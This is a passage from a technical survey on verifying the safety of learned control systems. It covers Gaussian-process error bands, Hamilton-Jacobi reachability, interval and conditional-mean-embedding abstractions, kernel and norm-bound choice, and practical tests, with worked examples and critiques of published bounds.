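KBSE did best on the walker and the ant, where it earned far more reward than the other algorithms and had no violations. On the two smallest tasks it did no better than the others, and on the pendulum it had the lowest reward of all five. The algorithms with zero cost on the mountain car earned no reward either. All the average costs and episode lengths are multiples of 0.2, which suggests five test episodes per task. Five runs without a violation are as weak evidence of safety here as they were for the racing car.

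Exploration was often unsafe. The ant violated its requirement in about one in six of its 600,000 training steps. Majumdar and colleagues explain that violations occur when the search for a safe action has no solution, and report that they became much rarer late in training. The decline is clear for the humanoid, which had 90 per cent of its violations in the first fifth of training. The pendulum's first 90 per cent were spread over 82 per cent of training, so its violation rate near the end was still about half the average.

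The certified probabilities do not follow from the theorem, because the printed formula sets $c$ to the smallest value that the growth condition requires at any state. To cover every state, $c$ has to be the largest such value. With the correct formula, if the kernel estimate is a true average, $c\ge\varepsilon\bar B$, since this kernel has amplitude 1. Because $\nu$ is at most $\bar B$, the bound on the probability of becoming unsafe is then at least $\varepsilon T$. A bound on a probability is informative only if it is below 1. For 2,000 transitions, Majumdar and colleagues use a radius of $\varepsilon=0.093$, and most of the tasks last 1,000 steps, so $\varepsilon T$ is 93. Even if the radius were computed from all one million of the humanoid's training steps, $\varepsilon T$ would still be about 4.

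The stated confidence is too high as well. Majumdar and colleagues set $\rho=10^{-5}$ but appear to have used a base-10 logarithm where the formula needs a natural logarithm. The radius of 0.093 gives 99.3 per cent confidence instead of 99.999, and only if the samples are independent and come from a single distribution. Random draws from a store of consecutive transitions, collected in many states under a changing policy, do not meet that condition.

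## Verifying through a learned model of the dynamics

The barrier method derives a certificate from recorded transitions without learning a model of the dynamics. Another option is to learn a model first, then verify it with a tool that requires equations. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) call this the indirect approach in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*. They note that its main weakness is the mismatch between the learned model and the real system, which is hard to quantify for nonlinear systems.

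A Gaussian process helps because it gives an error band, and a verifier can treat the band's width as extra uncertainty about the motion. If the policy is already running, the learned function can model the whole closed loop, so a neural controller doesn't have to be analyzed separately.

### The error band around the learned dynamics

Let $f(x)$ be one coordinate of the next state, as a function of the current state. Suppose that its RKHS norm is at most $B$, and that each of $N$ measurements has independent noise whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $R$. Chowdhury and Gopalan proved in 2017 that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the noise in the data,

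$$|f(x)-m(x)|\le\beta\,\sigma(x)\ \text{ for every } x,\qquad \beta=B+R\sqrt{2\bigl(\gamma_N+1+\ln(1/\delta)\bigr)} .$$

Here $m$ and $\sigma$ are the usual prediction and standard deviation, computed with $\sigma_n^2=1+2/N$ whatever the true noise is. Without noise, the formula reduces to the earlier bound $B\,\sigma(x)$. The second term accounts for noise in the data and contains the information gain $\gamma_N$, the largest value of $\tfrac12\ln\det(I+K/\sigma_n^2)$ over all choices of $N$ points, which measures how much can be learned about the function from $N$ noisy measurements.

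*Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression* (Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues, 2022) bases its verification on this theorem. The printed formula multiplies all of $\beta$ by $R/\sigma_n$, which must be a mistake, because noise-free data would then give a band of zero width everywhere. For a kernel with $k(x,x)=1$, the paper bounds the information gain by $N\ln(1+1/\sigma_n^2)$. It also proposes calculating $B$ from the largest value of $f$, which can make $B$ too small. A function that falls from 1 to 0 over a tenth of a length scale has a norm of about 10, but the proposed formula gives about 1.

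The two-point example from the introduction to Gaussian processes, now with 50 noisy measurements at each of $x=0$ and $x=1$, shows how the band widens. With $B=2$, $R=0.1$ and 95 per cent confidence, the information gain is at most 68.3, so $\beta=2+0.1\sqrt{2(68.3+1+3.0)}\approx3.2$.

| $x$ | Standard deviation | Half-width of the band |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
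| 2 | 0.75 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 3.16 |

The norm bound alone limits $|f|$ to 2, so the data add nothing at $x=3$. At the data, the average of 50 measurements with noise of 0.1 is typically off by only 0.014, but the band is much wider because $\sigma_n$ is about ten times the true noise. More general versions of the theorem allow $\sigma_n$ to equal the true noise level, which in this example narrows the band at the data to about 0.10 but widens it farther from the data.

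More data should narrow the band, but the crude bound on the information gain limits how far. This bound grows in proportion to $N$, so $\beta$ grows like $\sqrt N$, while $\sigma$ can shrink no faster than $1/\sqrt N$. The half-width therefore never falls below about $1.2R$. For the squared-exponential kernel, the true information gain grows only like a power of $\ln N$, so a sharper bound removes this limit.

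### A disturbance range for the Hamilton-Jacobi solver

A Hamilton-Jacobi solver requires a range for the disturbance. If the engineer sets the range too wide, the safe set shrinks or disappears, and if the range is too narrow, the safe set is wrong. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Akametalu and colleagues proposed in 2014 to learn the range with a Gaussian process. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) extended the method, and a journal version followed in 2019.

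They start from an approximate model and treat everything it misses as an unknown function $d(x)$ of the state. The difference between the measured velocity and the model's prediction gives a noisy value of $d$ at each visited state. A Gaussian process fitted to these values provides the range

$$\hat D(x)=[\,m(x)-z\,\sigma(x),\;m(x)+z\,\sigma(x)\,],$$

and the solver lets the disturbance take any value in it. For one unknown component and 95 per cent, $z=1.96$. For three components $z$ rises to 2.39, so that all three ranges hold together. The safety filter then works as before, with the learning controller in charge while $V$ is positive.

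This range, like the band in the grid correction, holds only at one state at a time. Fisac and colleagues show that the safety controller can still protect the vehicle if the range is correct everywhere on one surface $V=\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between zero and the current value of $V$. The vehicle has to cross that surface to leave the set of states with $V\ge\alpha$, and the controller can keep it from crossing even if the model is wrong elsewhere.

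Ideally the filter would track the probability that such a surface exists. That requires a joint probability over many states, and the numerical methods of the time handled only about 25. The paper therefore also proposes a local test, based on the probability, given the latest measurements, that $d$ at the current state lies within the range used to compute $V$. If new data halve the standard deviation and move the mean by two of the old standard deviations, this probability falls from 95 to 47 per cent, and the safety controller takes over if the threshold is higher than that. The local test guarantees only that the computed value is unlikely to fall at that moment, not that the system will remain safe over the whole run.

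Fisac and colleagues tested the method on a real quadrotor that learned to follow a vertical path near the ground. The quadrotor started in mid-air with an untrained controller and never crashed. They then switched on a fan, a disturbance the vehicle had not encountered before. The vehicle backed away from the disturbed region when it used the local test, but without the test the fan could drive the vehicle into the ground even under the safety controller.

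Updating the range requires solving the variational inequality again, which took seconds to minutes for the simple quadrotor model. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) describes recomputing the whole safe set during operation as infeasible for most realistic systems.

The pessimistic rate $\hat H^\beta$ of Oh and colleagues is the latest version of this idea. It needs no approximate model and uses a factor large enough for all states at once. They compared it with an older method that replaces the Gaussian process with a single limit on how fast the velocity can change between states. On the system drawn from a Gaussian process, the older method recovered 51 per cent of the safe states, while theirs recovered 68 to 79 per cent with the factor calibrated at the solver's grid points. On a system of random polynomials with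 50 observations, the older method recovered 11 per cent and theirs 92 per cent. A global limit has to allow for the fastest change anywhere, so it inflates the uncertainty even where the motion is smooth. Both systems have only two state variables.

### Exploring inside a Lyapunov level set

A controller that learns on the real machine must decide which actions are safe to try. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) base this decision on a Lyapunov function $v$, which is zero at a goal state and positive elsewhere. If every step from a state in the set where $v(x)\le c$ lowers $v$, the system stays in that set and eventually reaches the goal. To rule out collisions as well, $c$ must be small enough that the set contains no unsafe state.

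The next state is known only up to the error band. If $v$ changes by at most $L_v$ per unit of distance, its next value is at most

$$v(m(x,u))+L_v\,\beta\,\sigma(x,u),$$

and an action passes if this upper limit is below the current value. Since nobody can check every state, the method checks a grid and demands an extra decrease of $L_\Delta\tau$. Here $\tau$ is the largest distance from any state to a grid point, and $L_\Delta=L_vL_f(L_\pi+1)+L_v$ depends on how steep the dynamics and the policy are.

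Suppose $v=1$ at the current state, the model predicts a next value of 0.6, the band adds 0.2, and all three steepness constants are 1. Then $L_\Delta=3$. With $\tau=0.05$, the next value has to stay below 0.85, and the upper bound of $0.6+0.2=0.8$ passes. A grid twice as coarse lowers the limit to 0.7, so the same action fails. If the model is slightly less certain about an action and the band adds 0.3, the bound rises to 0.9 and the action fails even on the finer grid. The condition can never hold where $v\le L_\Delta\tau$, because $v$ cannot become negative. Close to the goal, the method therefore has to rely on an initial policy, which Berkenkamp and colleagues assume is stable there.

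The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Find all pairs of state and action that pass the test.
2. Choose the policy that uses only such pairs and has the largest possible $c$.
3. Try an informative action from which the system provably stays inside the set, and add the measurement to the data.

Each measurement narrows the band, so more pairs pass and the set can grow. The policy may therefore explore only where the model is already fairly certain, and exploring there extends that region. In a simulation, a neural network learned this way to balance an inverted pendulum without letting it fall during training.

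### From the band to ranges of transition probabilities

A finite abstraction replaces the continuous system with a finite number of cells. The probability of moving from one cell to another depends on where in the cell the system is and on the true dynamics, so it can only be bounded by an interval. The result is an interval Markov decision process if several actions are available, or an interval Markov chain if the policy is fixed.

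The vehicle from the earlier lane example now has a continuous offset $x$. The centre cell contains offsets up to 0.5 metres on either side, the edge cell contains those from 0.5 to 1.5 metres, and anything beyond is unsafe. The next offset is $f(x)$ plus Gaussian noise with a known standard deviation of 0.4. The learned mean for $f(x)$ is $x/2$, with a band of $\pm0.05$ in the centre, where there is plenty of data, and $\pm0.25$ at the edge.

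From the centre cell, $|f|$ is then at most 0.3. From the edge cell, $f$ can be anywhere from 0 to 1.0 on the vehicle's own side. The ranges run from the lowest to the highest Gaussian probability over these values.

| From | To centre | To edge | To unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Centre | 0.669–0.789 | 0.211–0.330 | 0.0002–0.0014 |
| Edge | 0.106–0.789 | 0.211–0.789 | 0.0002–0.106 |

The backward recursion for the safety probability now assumes the worst at each step. It gives the most dangerous cell as much probability as the ranges allow, then the next most dangerous. With one step left, the probability of staying safe is at least 0.9986 from the centre and 0.894 from the edge. With two steps left, it is at least

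$$0.669\times0.9986+0.330\times0.894\approx0.963$$

from the centre. Taking the best case at each step gives an upper limit of 0.9996. If the error band is right everywhere, the true safety probability lies between these limits for every start in the centre cell.

If $f$ is exactly $x/2$, the true probability is at least 0.998. The bound is lower for two reasons. First, the edge cell groups a vehicle at 0.6 metres with one at 1.5, and the recursion always uses the worse case. Very small cells with the same band would raise the bound to 0.993. Second, the band makes the recursion underestimate the controller's correction. Knowing $f$ exactly, with the same three cells, would raise the bound to just under 0.99. Reaching the true value requires both very small cells and exact knowledge of $f$.

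*Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2020) first combined a Gaussian process with such an abstraction, and Jackson and colleagues developed the approach fully. Their method sorts cells by whether the system starting there meets its requirement, does not meet it, or cannot be classified because the ranges are too wide. In a linear example, the undecided region shrank as the data grew from 100 to 500 to 2,000 points, but at a decreasing rate.

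Their probabilities have an unusual meaning because the state moves without noise and only the measurements are noisy. If the model maps one cell well inside another, the transition is certain unless the model error exceeds the distance to the edge. They therefore use their confidence that the error is within that distance as the lower limit on the transition probability. If the model maps the cell across an edge, the probability can be anywhere from 0 to 1. When the learned function is the whole closed loop and depends only on the state, every run from a given state is the same, so "at least 95 per cent" is a statement about the dataset. Runs from the same state can differ if the policy uses the noisy measurements to choose among several actions.

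One can also choose new data to suit the abstraction. The method in *Safe Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Planning via Interval MDP Abstraction* (2022) looks for cycles of cells that the system can travel through without violating its requirement, then samples the unknown dynamics along them.

### An abstraction built from conditional mean embeddings

A Gaussian process model of $f$ describes noise only as a term added to the next state. The conditional mean embedding represents the whole distribution of the next state, so it also covers noise whose shape depends on the current state. *Data-Driven Control via Conditional Mean Embeddings* (Gracia and Lahijanian, December 2025) gives the first finite abstraction of such an embedding with a proof. The abstraction is an *uncertain* Markov decision process, in which each cell has a set of possible distributions over next cells instead of a separate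 probability range for each next cell.

The procedure has four steps:

1. For each available action, collect transitions and compute the estimated embedding $\hat\mu$.
2. Divide the state space into cells $s$ with centres $c_s$.
3. For each cell and action, allow every distribution $\gamma$ over the cells that satisfies
$$\Bigl\|\sum_{s'}\gamma(s')\,k(\cdot,c_{s'})-\hat\mu(c_s)\Bigr\|\le\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+\varepsilon_3 .$$
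4. Work backwards, choosing for each cell the action with the best worst case. Each worst case is a convex optimisation problem, which standard solvers can handle.

Of the three radii, $\varepsilon_1$ covers the error of the estimate, $\varepsilon_2$ covers the largest change in the estimate between a cell's centre and any other point in the cell, and $\varepsilon_3$ covers the error from moving every next state to the centre of its cell. Verifying a finished policy, instead of searching for one, omits the choice of action.

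Gracia and Lahijanian assume that the true embedding lies in the kernel's space and, with confidence $1-\delta$, within $\varepsilon_1$ of the estimate. They also assume that the next state always stays in a bounded region. They prove that the set in the third step then contains the true distribution for every state in the cell. So, with the same confidence, the probability of reaching a target while avoiding the unsafe set lies between the computed limits for every starting state.

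The proof requires $\varepsilon_1$ to bound the error at each state, but the assumption uses it to bound the norm of the whole map. The norm bound guarantees the bound at each state only if $k(x,x)\le1$. In the case study $k(x,x)=100$, so the error at a state could be as large as $10\varepsilon_1$.

The case study is a thermostat with two actions, on and off, that must keep a room between 19 and 22 degrees for 15 steps. Gracia and Lahijanian used 7,000 transitions per action and compared their method with the robust recursion in *Distributionally Robust Optimal and Safe Control of Stochastic Systems*. The table gives the computed lower limit and the safety probability in 500 simulated runs per state, both averaged over the starting cells.

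| Cells | Limit, new method | Simulated | Limit, Romao and colleagues | Simulated | Synthesis time, new method (min) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 35 | 0.064 | 0.991 | 0.250 | 0.982 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.300 | 0.992 | 0.117 | 0.988 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 0.612 | 0.989 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 0.712 | 0.990 | 0 | 0.610 | 220 |

The new limits improve as the number of cells grows, mainly because $\varepsilon_3$ is proportional to the cell width. It is about 0.86 for 35 cells and 0.03 for 1,000. With 35 cells, the worst case can shift about 11 per cent of the probability by a whole degree at every step, which over 15 steps rules out almost any guarantee. With 1,000 cells, it can shift about 0.7 per cent.

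Romao and colleagues get the opposite trend. They also allow every embedding within a radius $\varepsilon$ of the estimate, but they calculate the worst case as the estimated expectation of the value function minus a penalty, $\varepsilon$ times the function's RKHS norm. The value function jumps at the edge of the safe range, and the RKHS contains no function with that jump, so they fit a smooth function through a finite number of points. When the points are closer together, the smooth function has to fall more steeply and its norm is larger, so a finer grid increases the penalty. With 1,000 points the limit is zero, and the policy itself gets worse because the recursion's values no longer separate good actions from bad ones. Gracia and Lahijanian don't need the value function's norm because they search directly over distributions on the cells.

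Neither result comes with an established confidence level. Romao and colleagues vary the radius by hand to show its effect. Gracia and Lahijanian report a radius of $\varepsilon_1=0.035$ for 1,000 cells without explaining how they set it. They do prove an explicit formula for the radius when the system's motion changes at a limited rate and one draws $N$ samples from each point of a grid. For this kernel and $N=7{,}000$, the formula gives a radius of at least 0.12 before any allowance for confidence. A radius of 0.035 with 90 per cent confidence would require more than 800,000 samples from each grid point. The limit of 0.712 is therefore conditional on the radius, like the barrier certificates of Schön and colleagues.

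In a second test, the thermostat has to reach a temperature between 20.25 and 20.75 degrees without leaving the safe range, with no deadline. Gracia and Lahijanian found high and tight limits here too, and the simulations agreed with these limits.

### The cost of more cells and more data

The thermostat has one state variable. At the same resolution, a system with two variables would need a million cells, and one with three would need a billion. Each backward step requires solving an optimisation problem for every cell and action. Each problem has as many unknowns as there are cells, so the work grows much faster than the number of cells.

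Interval abstractions require less computation, but the amount grows in the same way. For a nonlinear system with two variables, Jackson and colleagues used 128 cells per dimension, or 16,384 in total, and the verification took 91.2 hours. Most of that time was spent bounding the Gaussian process over each cell, at about 20 seconds per cell. At the same resolution, a third variable would raise the total to 2.1 million cells and the time to about 16 months. A fourth would raise the time to about 170 years.

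More data also increase the computation required. Inverting the kernel matrix takes time cubic in the number of data points, and the bound over a cell is a sum with one term per data point. Jackson and colleagues found that for a fixed search effort, this bound can become looser as the dataset grows, so each cell must be split further to benefit from the new data. Barrier certificates need no abstraction into cells, so Samari and colleagues present them as the alternative for larger systems.

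## Choosing the kernel and the data, and detecting failure

Every procedure described so far requires the user to choose a kernel and its length scale, a norm bound or a radius, and the data. The guarantee depends on these choices, and a bad choice often makes a result look better than it is.

### A post between two measurements

Suppose a vehicle's path runs $x$ metres to the side of a thin post. The gap is $|x|$ metres, so the vehicle hits the post at $x=0$. An engineer who doesn't know this formula measures the gap at $x=-1$ and $x=1$, gets 1 metre both times, and fits a Gaussian process with the squared-exponential kernel. The table gives the predicted gap at $x=0$ for three length scales.

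| Length scale | Prediction | Standard deviation | 95 per cent band | Log marginal likelihood |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.98 | −1.65 to 2.19 | −2.84 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 0.59 | −0.09 to 2.23 | −2.71 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.08 | 0.90 to 1.20 | −1.88 |

With a length scale of 3 metres, points one metre apart have a similarity of 0.95, so two measurements seem to leave little uncertainty about the value between them. The uncertainty band puts the gap between the vehicle and the post at about a metre, but the vehicle actually hits the post.

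Choosing the length scale by marginal likelihood selects the worst of the three here, and the likelihood would keep rising for longer ones, because a constant function fits two equal measurements best. Predicting each measurement from the other also favours long length scales. Only a measurement closer to the post can reveal the mistake.

When the right length scale is uncertain, one that is too short is usually safer than one that is too long. Every function in the RKHS of a squared-exponential kernel also belongs to the RKHS for any shorter length scale, and halving the length scale multiplies the function's norm by at most $2^{n/2}$ in $n$ dimensions, or about 2.8 in three. A longer length scale can put the function outside the RKHS. A short length scale widens the band between data points, so the user certifies fewer states. The exception is a procedure in which missing data lower the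 estimated risk, as probably happened with the overtaking car's barrier certificate.

### Kinks and contacts

The gap $|x|$ has a kink at the post, so it lies outside the squared-exponential kernel's space for every length scale. It is in the space of the Abel kernel, the roughest of the common Matérn kernels. One can see the difference by adding measurements and computing the smallest norm of any function that passes through all of them. Both kernels in the table have a length scale of 1.

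| Measurements between −1 and 1 | Abel kernel | Squared-exponential kernel |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.52 | 2.24 |
| 5 | 1.53 | 5.25 |

The norm levels off at 1.53, the norm of $|x|$ itself, for the Abel kernel but grows without limit for the squared-exponential kernel. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, point out that such growth makes it easy to detect that a function lies outside the RKHS, at least when the measurements have no noise.

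*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) treats membership of the unknown function in the RKHS as a mild assumption, because for many kernels, functions in the space can approximate it arbitrarily closely. But closer approximations of a kinked function have larger and larger norms, and the error bound grows with the norm.

With more state variables, the Abel kernel no longer helps. A kink then usually runs along a surface, such as the states from which turning left and turning right are equally good. With $n$ state variables, functions in a Matérn kernel's space have more than $n/2$ derivatives, in an averaged sense that allows fractions. A function with a kink along a surface has fewer than $3/2$, so no Matérn kernel's space contains it when $n$ is three or more. The user then has to fit separate models on the two sides of the kink or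 settle for an empirical band.

Contact is harder still, because the next state can jump. Suppose a ball falls at 2 metres per second and rebounds at the same speed. If it starts just too high to reach the floor within the time step, it is still falling at the end. If it starts slightly lower, it is rising. The next velocity therefore differs by 4 metres per second between neighbouring states, so any continuous estimate is wrong by at least 2 metres per second somewhere near the jump. Noise in the motion helps, as it does in the backward recursion for the safety probability. If there is little noise, one can fit separate models for free motion and contact, and allow states near the switch to follow either model.

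| Kernel | In its favour | Sign of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | Narrow bands from few data; the Fourier barrier method is built on it | Smallest norm keeps growing; misses cluster at kinks and contacts |
| Matérn with one or two derivatives | Suits smooth motion without requiring infinitely many derivatives | The same signs, usually milder |
| Abel | Allows kinks with one state variable | Band too wide to certify anything |

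### Where a norm bound could come from

Even with a suitable kernel, the user needs an upper bound $B$ on the norm, and small errors in $B$ can matter. Wenzel and colleagues use a sharper form of the noise-free error bound, which subtracts the part of the norm that the data already account for:

$$|f(x)-m(x)|\le\sigma(x)\sqrt{B^2-\|m\|^2}.$$

With the Abel kernel and the two measurements beside the post, $B=1.53$ gives a gap of $0.65\pm0.66$ metres at $x=0$, which includes a collision. Lowering $B$ by only 2 per cent, to 1.50, narrows the interval to $0.65\pm0.61$ metres, which excludes one. The two measurements are compatible with any $B$ of 1.33 or more, including both of these values.

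The main critique of norm bounds comes from research on tuning controllers safely. SafeOpt, a widely used tuning algorithm, tries only settings for which a Gaussian process band predicts acceptable performance. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) note that its implementations replace the proven factor $\beta$ with a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one random function with a measurement noise of 0.1. With $\beta=2$, 2,862 runs tried an unsafe setting. With the proven factor and the true norm, none did. With the proven formula but a norm of 2.5, which is too low for this function, 1,338 runs (13 per cent) tried an unsafe setting, although the nominal limit was 1 per cent.

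The constant factor also fails unevenly. Over 100 random functions of norm 10, the function left the two-standard-deviation band somewhere in 27 per cent of datasets on average, but the standard deviation was 39 percentage points. The band must therefore have failed almost always for some functions and almost never for others, so success on one system is poor evidence for the next. (The data covered only a quarter of the interval on which they checked the band, which probably explains many of the failures.)

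A correct formula therefore still needs a correct norm, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive one from realistic engineering knowledge. Some of the descriptions they review express the norm as a limit of quantities computed from exact function values, which at any finite stage give only a lower bound. Others express it as a weighted sum or integral that penalises high frequencies, which helps intuition but doesn't turn a fact such as "this motor cannot exceed 3,000 revolutions" into a number. Choosing a very large $B$ doesn't solve the problem, because the band may become so wide that nothing passes, and without a sense of scale nobody can tell whether a given $B$ is large. The newer error bounds in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) still require a known kernel and a known norm bound.

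One option is to estimate the norm from data. Tokmak and colleagues generate 1,000 random functions from the kernel's space that fit the measurements, compute their norms and use the binomial condition given earlier for rollouts to choose one of the highest. For a bound that holds with probability 90 per cent, at 99 per cent confidence, this is roughly the 80th largest. The bound is either that norm or a separate estimate from a neural network, whichever is higher. In a test on 200 functions, the bound was too low for two, while the guarantee allows about 20.

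The proof assumes that the unknown function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior on the function. This matters in practice because the range from which the user draws the random weights largely determines the bound. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), an earlier version, instead assumed that the average norm of the random functions exceeds the unknown function's norm.

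Tokmak and colleagues also estimate separate norms for small cubes around the data. This suits control problems, in which the roughest behaviour often lies at the edge of the safe region. In their example, a system that multiplies its state by 0.9999 at each step settles, while one that multiplies it by 1.0001 diverges, so performance changes abruptly between two nearly identical settings. A single norm for the whole domain has to account for that change even if the controller never goes there.

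Wenzel and colleagues instead extrapolate the growth of the smallest norm as the measurements become denser. For a Matérn kernel and a function somewhat smoother than its space requires, the computed squared norm falls short of the true one by an amount that shrinks like a power of the largest gap $h$ between data points. They fit $c-c'h^{b}$ to the computed squared norms and take $\sqrt c$ as the estimate of the norm. A second version is meant to give an upper bound. On test functions with known norms, both versions were usually accurate to within 0.5 per cent. However, the "upper bound" for a sine wave was 4.49873, slightly below the true 4.49880, so the method should not count as a proof.

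This method needs noise-free values on a dense grid. It could work for a neural controller or a simulator, which a user can query at will, but not for a noisy log from a machine. The tests used two-dimensional grids with up to 81 points per dimension. The same spacing in three dimensions would require about 531,000 points, and the kernel matrix would take up about 2.3 terabytes.

Fiedler and colleagues prefer to replace the norm with a Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how fast the function can change. If the measurement noise never exceeds $E$, then a measurement $y_i$ at $x_i$ implies

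$$f(x)\ge y_i-E-L\,\|x-x_i\| .$$

For the post, with $L=1$ and $E=0$, the bounds on the gap at $x=0$ are 0 and 2 metres, so the engineer cannot certify that path. These bounds hold despite the kink, and their proof uses no kernel. The Gaussian process can still suggest where to measure next, since its errors would then only make the search less efficient. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving $L$ from physics or a high-fidelity simulation.

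An $L$ estimated from the data can be too small, which is the same problem as before. The two measurements beside the post are equal, so the slope between them is zero, and $L=0$ would imply a gap of 1 metre everywhere. A valid $L$ for the whole domain can also be very conservative, as Oh and colleagues' comparison shows, and Schön and colleagues argue that an RKHS assumption can be much more flexible. Still, a limit on speed or force is easier to defend in a safety claim than a norm that nobody can measure.

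### How large to make the radius

Methods based on the conditional mean embedding need a radius around the learned distribution instead of a band around a function. Schön and colleagues cite theoretical rates of order $\ln N/N$ for $N$ samples. These rates describe how fast the error shrinks, but its size also depends on constants, which in turn depend on quantities that Gracia and Lahijanian say are hard to bound.

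For the thermostat, their explicit formula requires more than 800,000 samples from each grid point. It also contains a term proportional to the distance between grid points. If temperature differences never grow in a step, keeping this term below their radius requires points at most 0.007 degrees apart. That means about 430 points across the safe range and over 300 million transitions for each action.

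To bootstrap the radius instead, one draws $N$ transitions from the dataset with replacement, recomputes the embedding, and records its distance from the original estimate. The radius is the 95th percentile of these distances over several hundred repetitions.

Such a radius measures how much the estimate would vary across similar samples. It can be a reasonable approximation when the data are independent and the kernel is suitable, but it is not a finite-sample guarantee, and it misses any error that all the resamples share. In the earlier lane example with a million transitions, the penalty $\lambda$ alone shifted an expectation by 0.12, while resampling would move it by less than 0.001. In a region without data, every resample gives an estimate close to zero, so the radius is small even though no data support the estimate.

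### Logged runs, gaps and old data

Schön and colleagues assume that the transitions start from states drawn independently and uniformly. Such data cover the whole domain, but collecting them requires placing the machine in arbitrary states, including dangerous ones. This is easy in a simulator, but a real machine usually produces trajectories, in which each state resembles the one before.

For trajectories, Schön and colleagues suggest replacing $N$ with an effective sample size. For the average of a series whose correlation decays geometrically, this is about $N(1-r)/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the correlation between neighbours. With $r=0.9$, 1,000 transitions are equivalent to about 53 independent ones, and a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ grows by a factor of 4.4. Starting many short runs from different states is better than keeping only every twentieth transition, which makes the data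 more nearly independent but discards information.

Trajectories also leave gaps, as in the cart-pole tests of Thorpe and colleagues. Gaps are likely when the domain contains many more cells one length scale wide than there are transitions in the data. A domain ten length scales wide in each direction contains 1,000 such cells with three state variables and a million with six, so 1,000 transitions would leave nearly all of the million cells empty.

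Data collected under an older policy come from a different closed-loop system. They are still usable with a kernel on state-action pairs if the log includes the actions and the old policy sometimes took actions similar to the new ones. Suppose the old policy steers by 0.2 at some state and the new one by 0.6. With a length scale of 0.1 for the action, the similarity is $e^{-8}$, or about 0.0003, so the old transition contributes almost nothing. Small random variations in the old policy's actions would have made the log more useful.

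The machine may also change, for example when its brakes wear. More data from before the change then narrow the confidence bounds without making the estimate more accurate. *Kernel conditional tests from learning-theoretic bounds* (2025) develops a test for finding states at which two sets of transitions have different outcomes. The test has finite-sample guarantees if the conditional expectations lie in the RKHS. In practice, the paper uses bootstrapping to get sharper thresholds and avoid parameters that users cannot determine, so an alarm threshold chosen this way has the limits described above. The test may also fail to raise an alarm because there are too few new data.

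### What approximation does to the guarantee

The computation time of exact kernel methods grows with the cube of the number of samples, so the simplest way to reduce it is to use fewer samples. If the user picks them without looking at the outcomes, the usual error bound still applies but is wider.

Random Fourier features approximate the kernel, and the approximation error affects the guarantee. With 1,000 features, two distant points whose similarity should be zero typically get a value of about $\pm0.02$. Reducing this to $\pm0.001$ takes about half a million features. The error in the standard deviation can be even larger. A model with $D$ cosines has only $D$ adjustable numbers, which $D$ noise-free measurements generally determine. The standard deviation then drops to zero everywhere, including in regions without data.

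Sparse methods summarise the data through a smaller set of chosen points. In the simplest version, the function is a sum of kernel functions centred at those points, so both the prediction and its standard deviation go to zero far from them. Better versions restore the uncertainty there, but a theorem about the exact Gaussian process doesn't automatically apply to them. To use the theorem, the user has to bound the difference between the approximate and exact results and add that bound to the confidence band. Comparing the two results on a subset small enough for exact computation exposes large errors but doesn't provide the bound.

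### Tests, in order

1. **Check coverage.** Run the current policy from the initial set and compute the standard deviation, or the sum of the kernel weights, at every state it visits. If the standard deviation is close to its value without data, or the weights sum to much less than 1, collect data there before going on.

2. **Calibrate on held-out runs.** Hold out whole runs, since neighbouring transitions from one run would make the test too easy. Then count misses as for the grid correction, with separate counts near kinks and contacts too. For a 95 per cent band, more than 65 misses among 1,000 independent errors is a warning. A band that is supposed to hold everywhere at once should have practically no misses, after allowing for measurement noise.

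3. **Repeat everything with new data.** Include the choice of length scale in each repetition. Then estimate the true safety probability from many fresh rollouts. Of 20 lower bounds with 95 per cent confidence, on average at most one should exceed it. If four or more do, the stated confidence is probably wrong.

4. **Sweep the length scale and the radius.** Try length scales from a third to three times the chosen one. In the post example, this would have exposed the narrow band at once. Increase the radius from zero and check that the certified probability falls about as fast as the theory requires. Decide beforehand which settings are plausible, and report the worst result among them instead of the best.

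5. **Search for violations.** Let an optimiser choose starting states and disturbances that bring the system as close as possible to the unsafe set. Begin where the certified margin is smallest, and use a stronger opponent than the one in the training rollouts. A confirmed violation in a state certified as safe in the worst case refutes the certificate. For a probabilistic certificate, repeat runs from the worst state found and compare the failure rate with the bound. After any correction, start again from the first test with fresh data.

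## Choosing between kernel and neural methods

According to Wang and colleagues, choosing a method for computing safe sets depends mainly on whether the equations of motion are available and how many state variables there are. They compared grids, barrier functions and neural networks on two racing problems, but did not include a kernel method. When kernel methods are also an option, the choice depends on the claim the verifier wants to make and on the form of the data as well, because most of the alternatives can't be used with a log of single transitions.

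### The methods side by side

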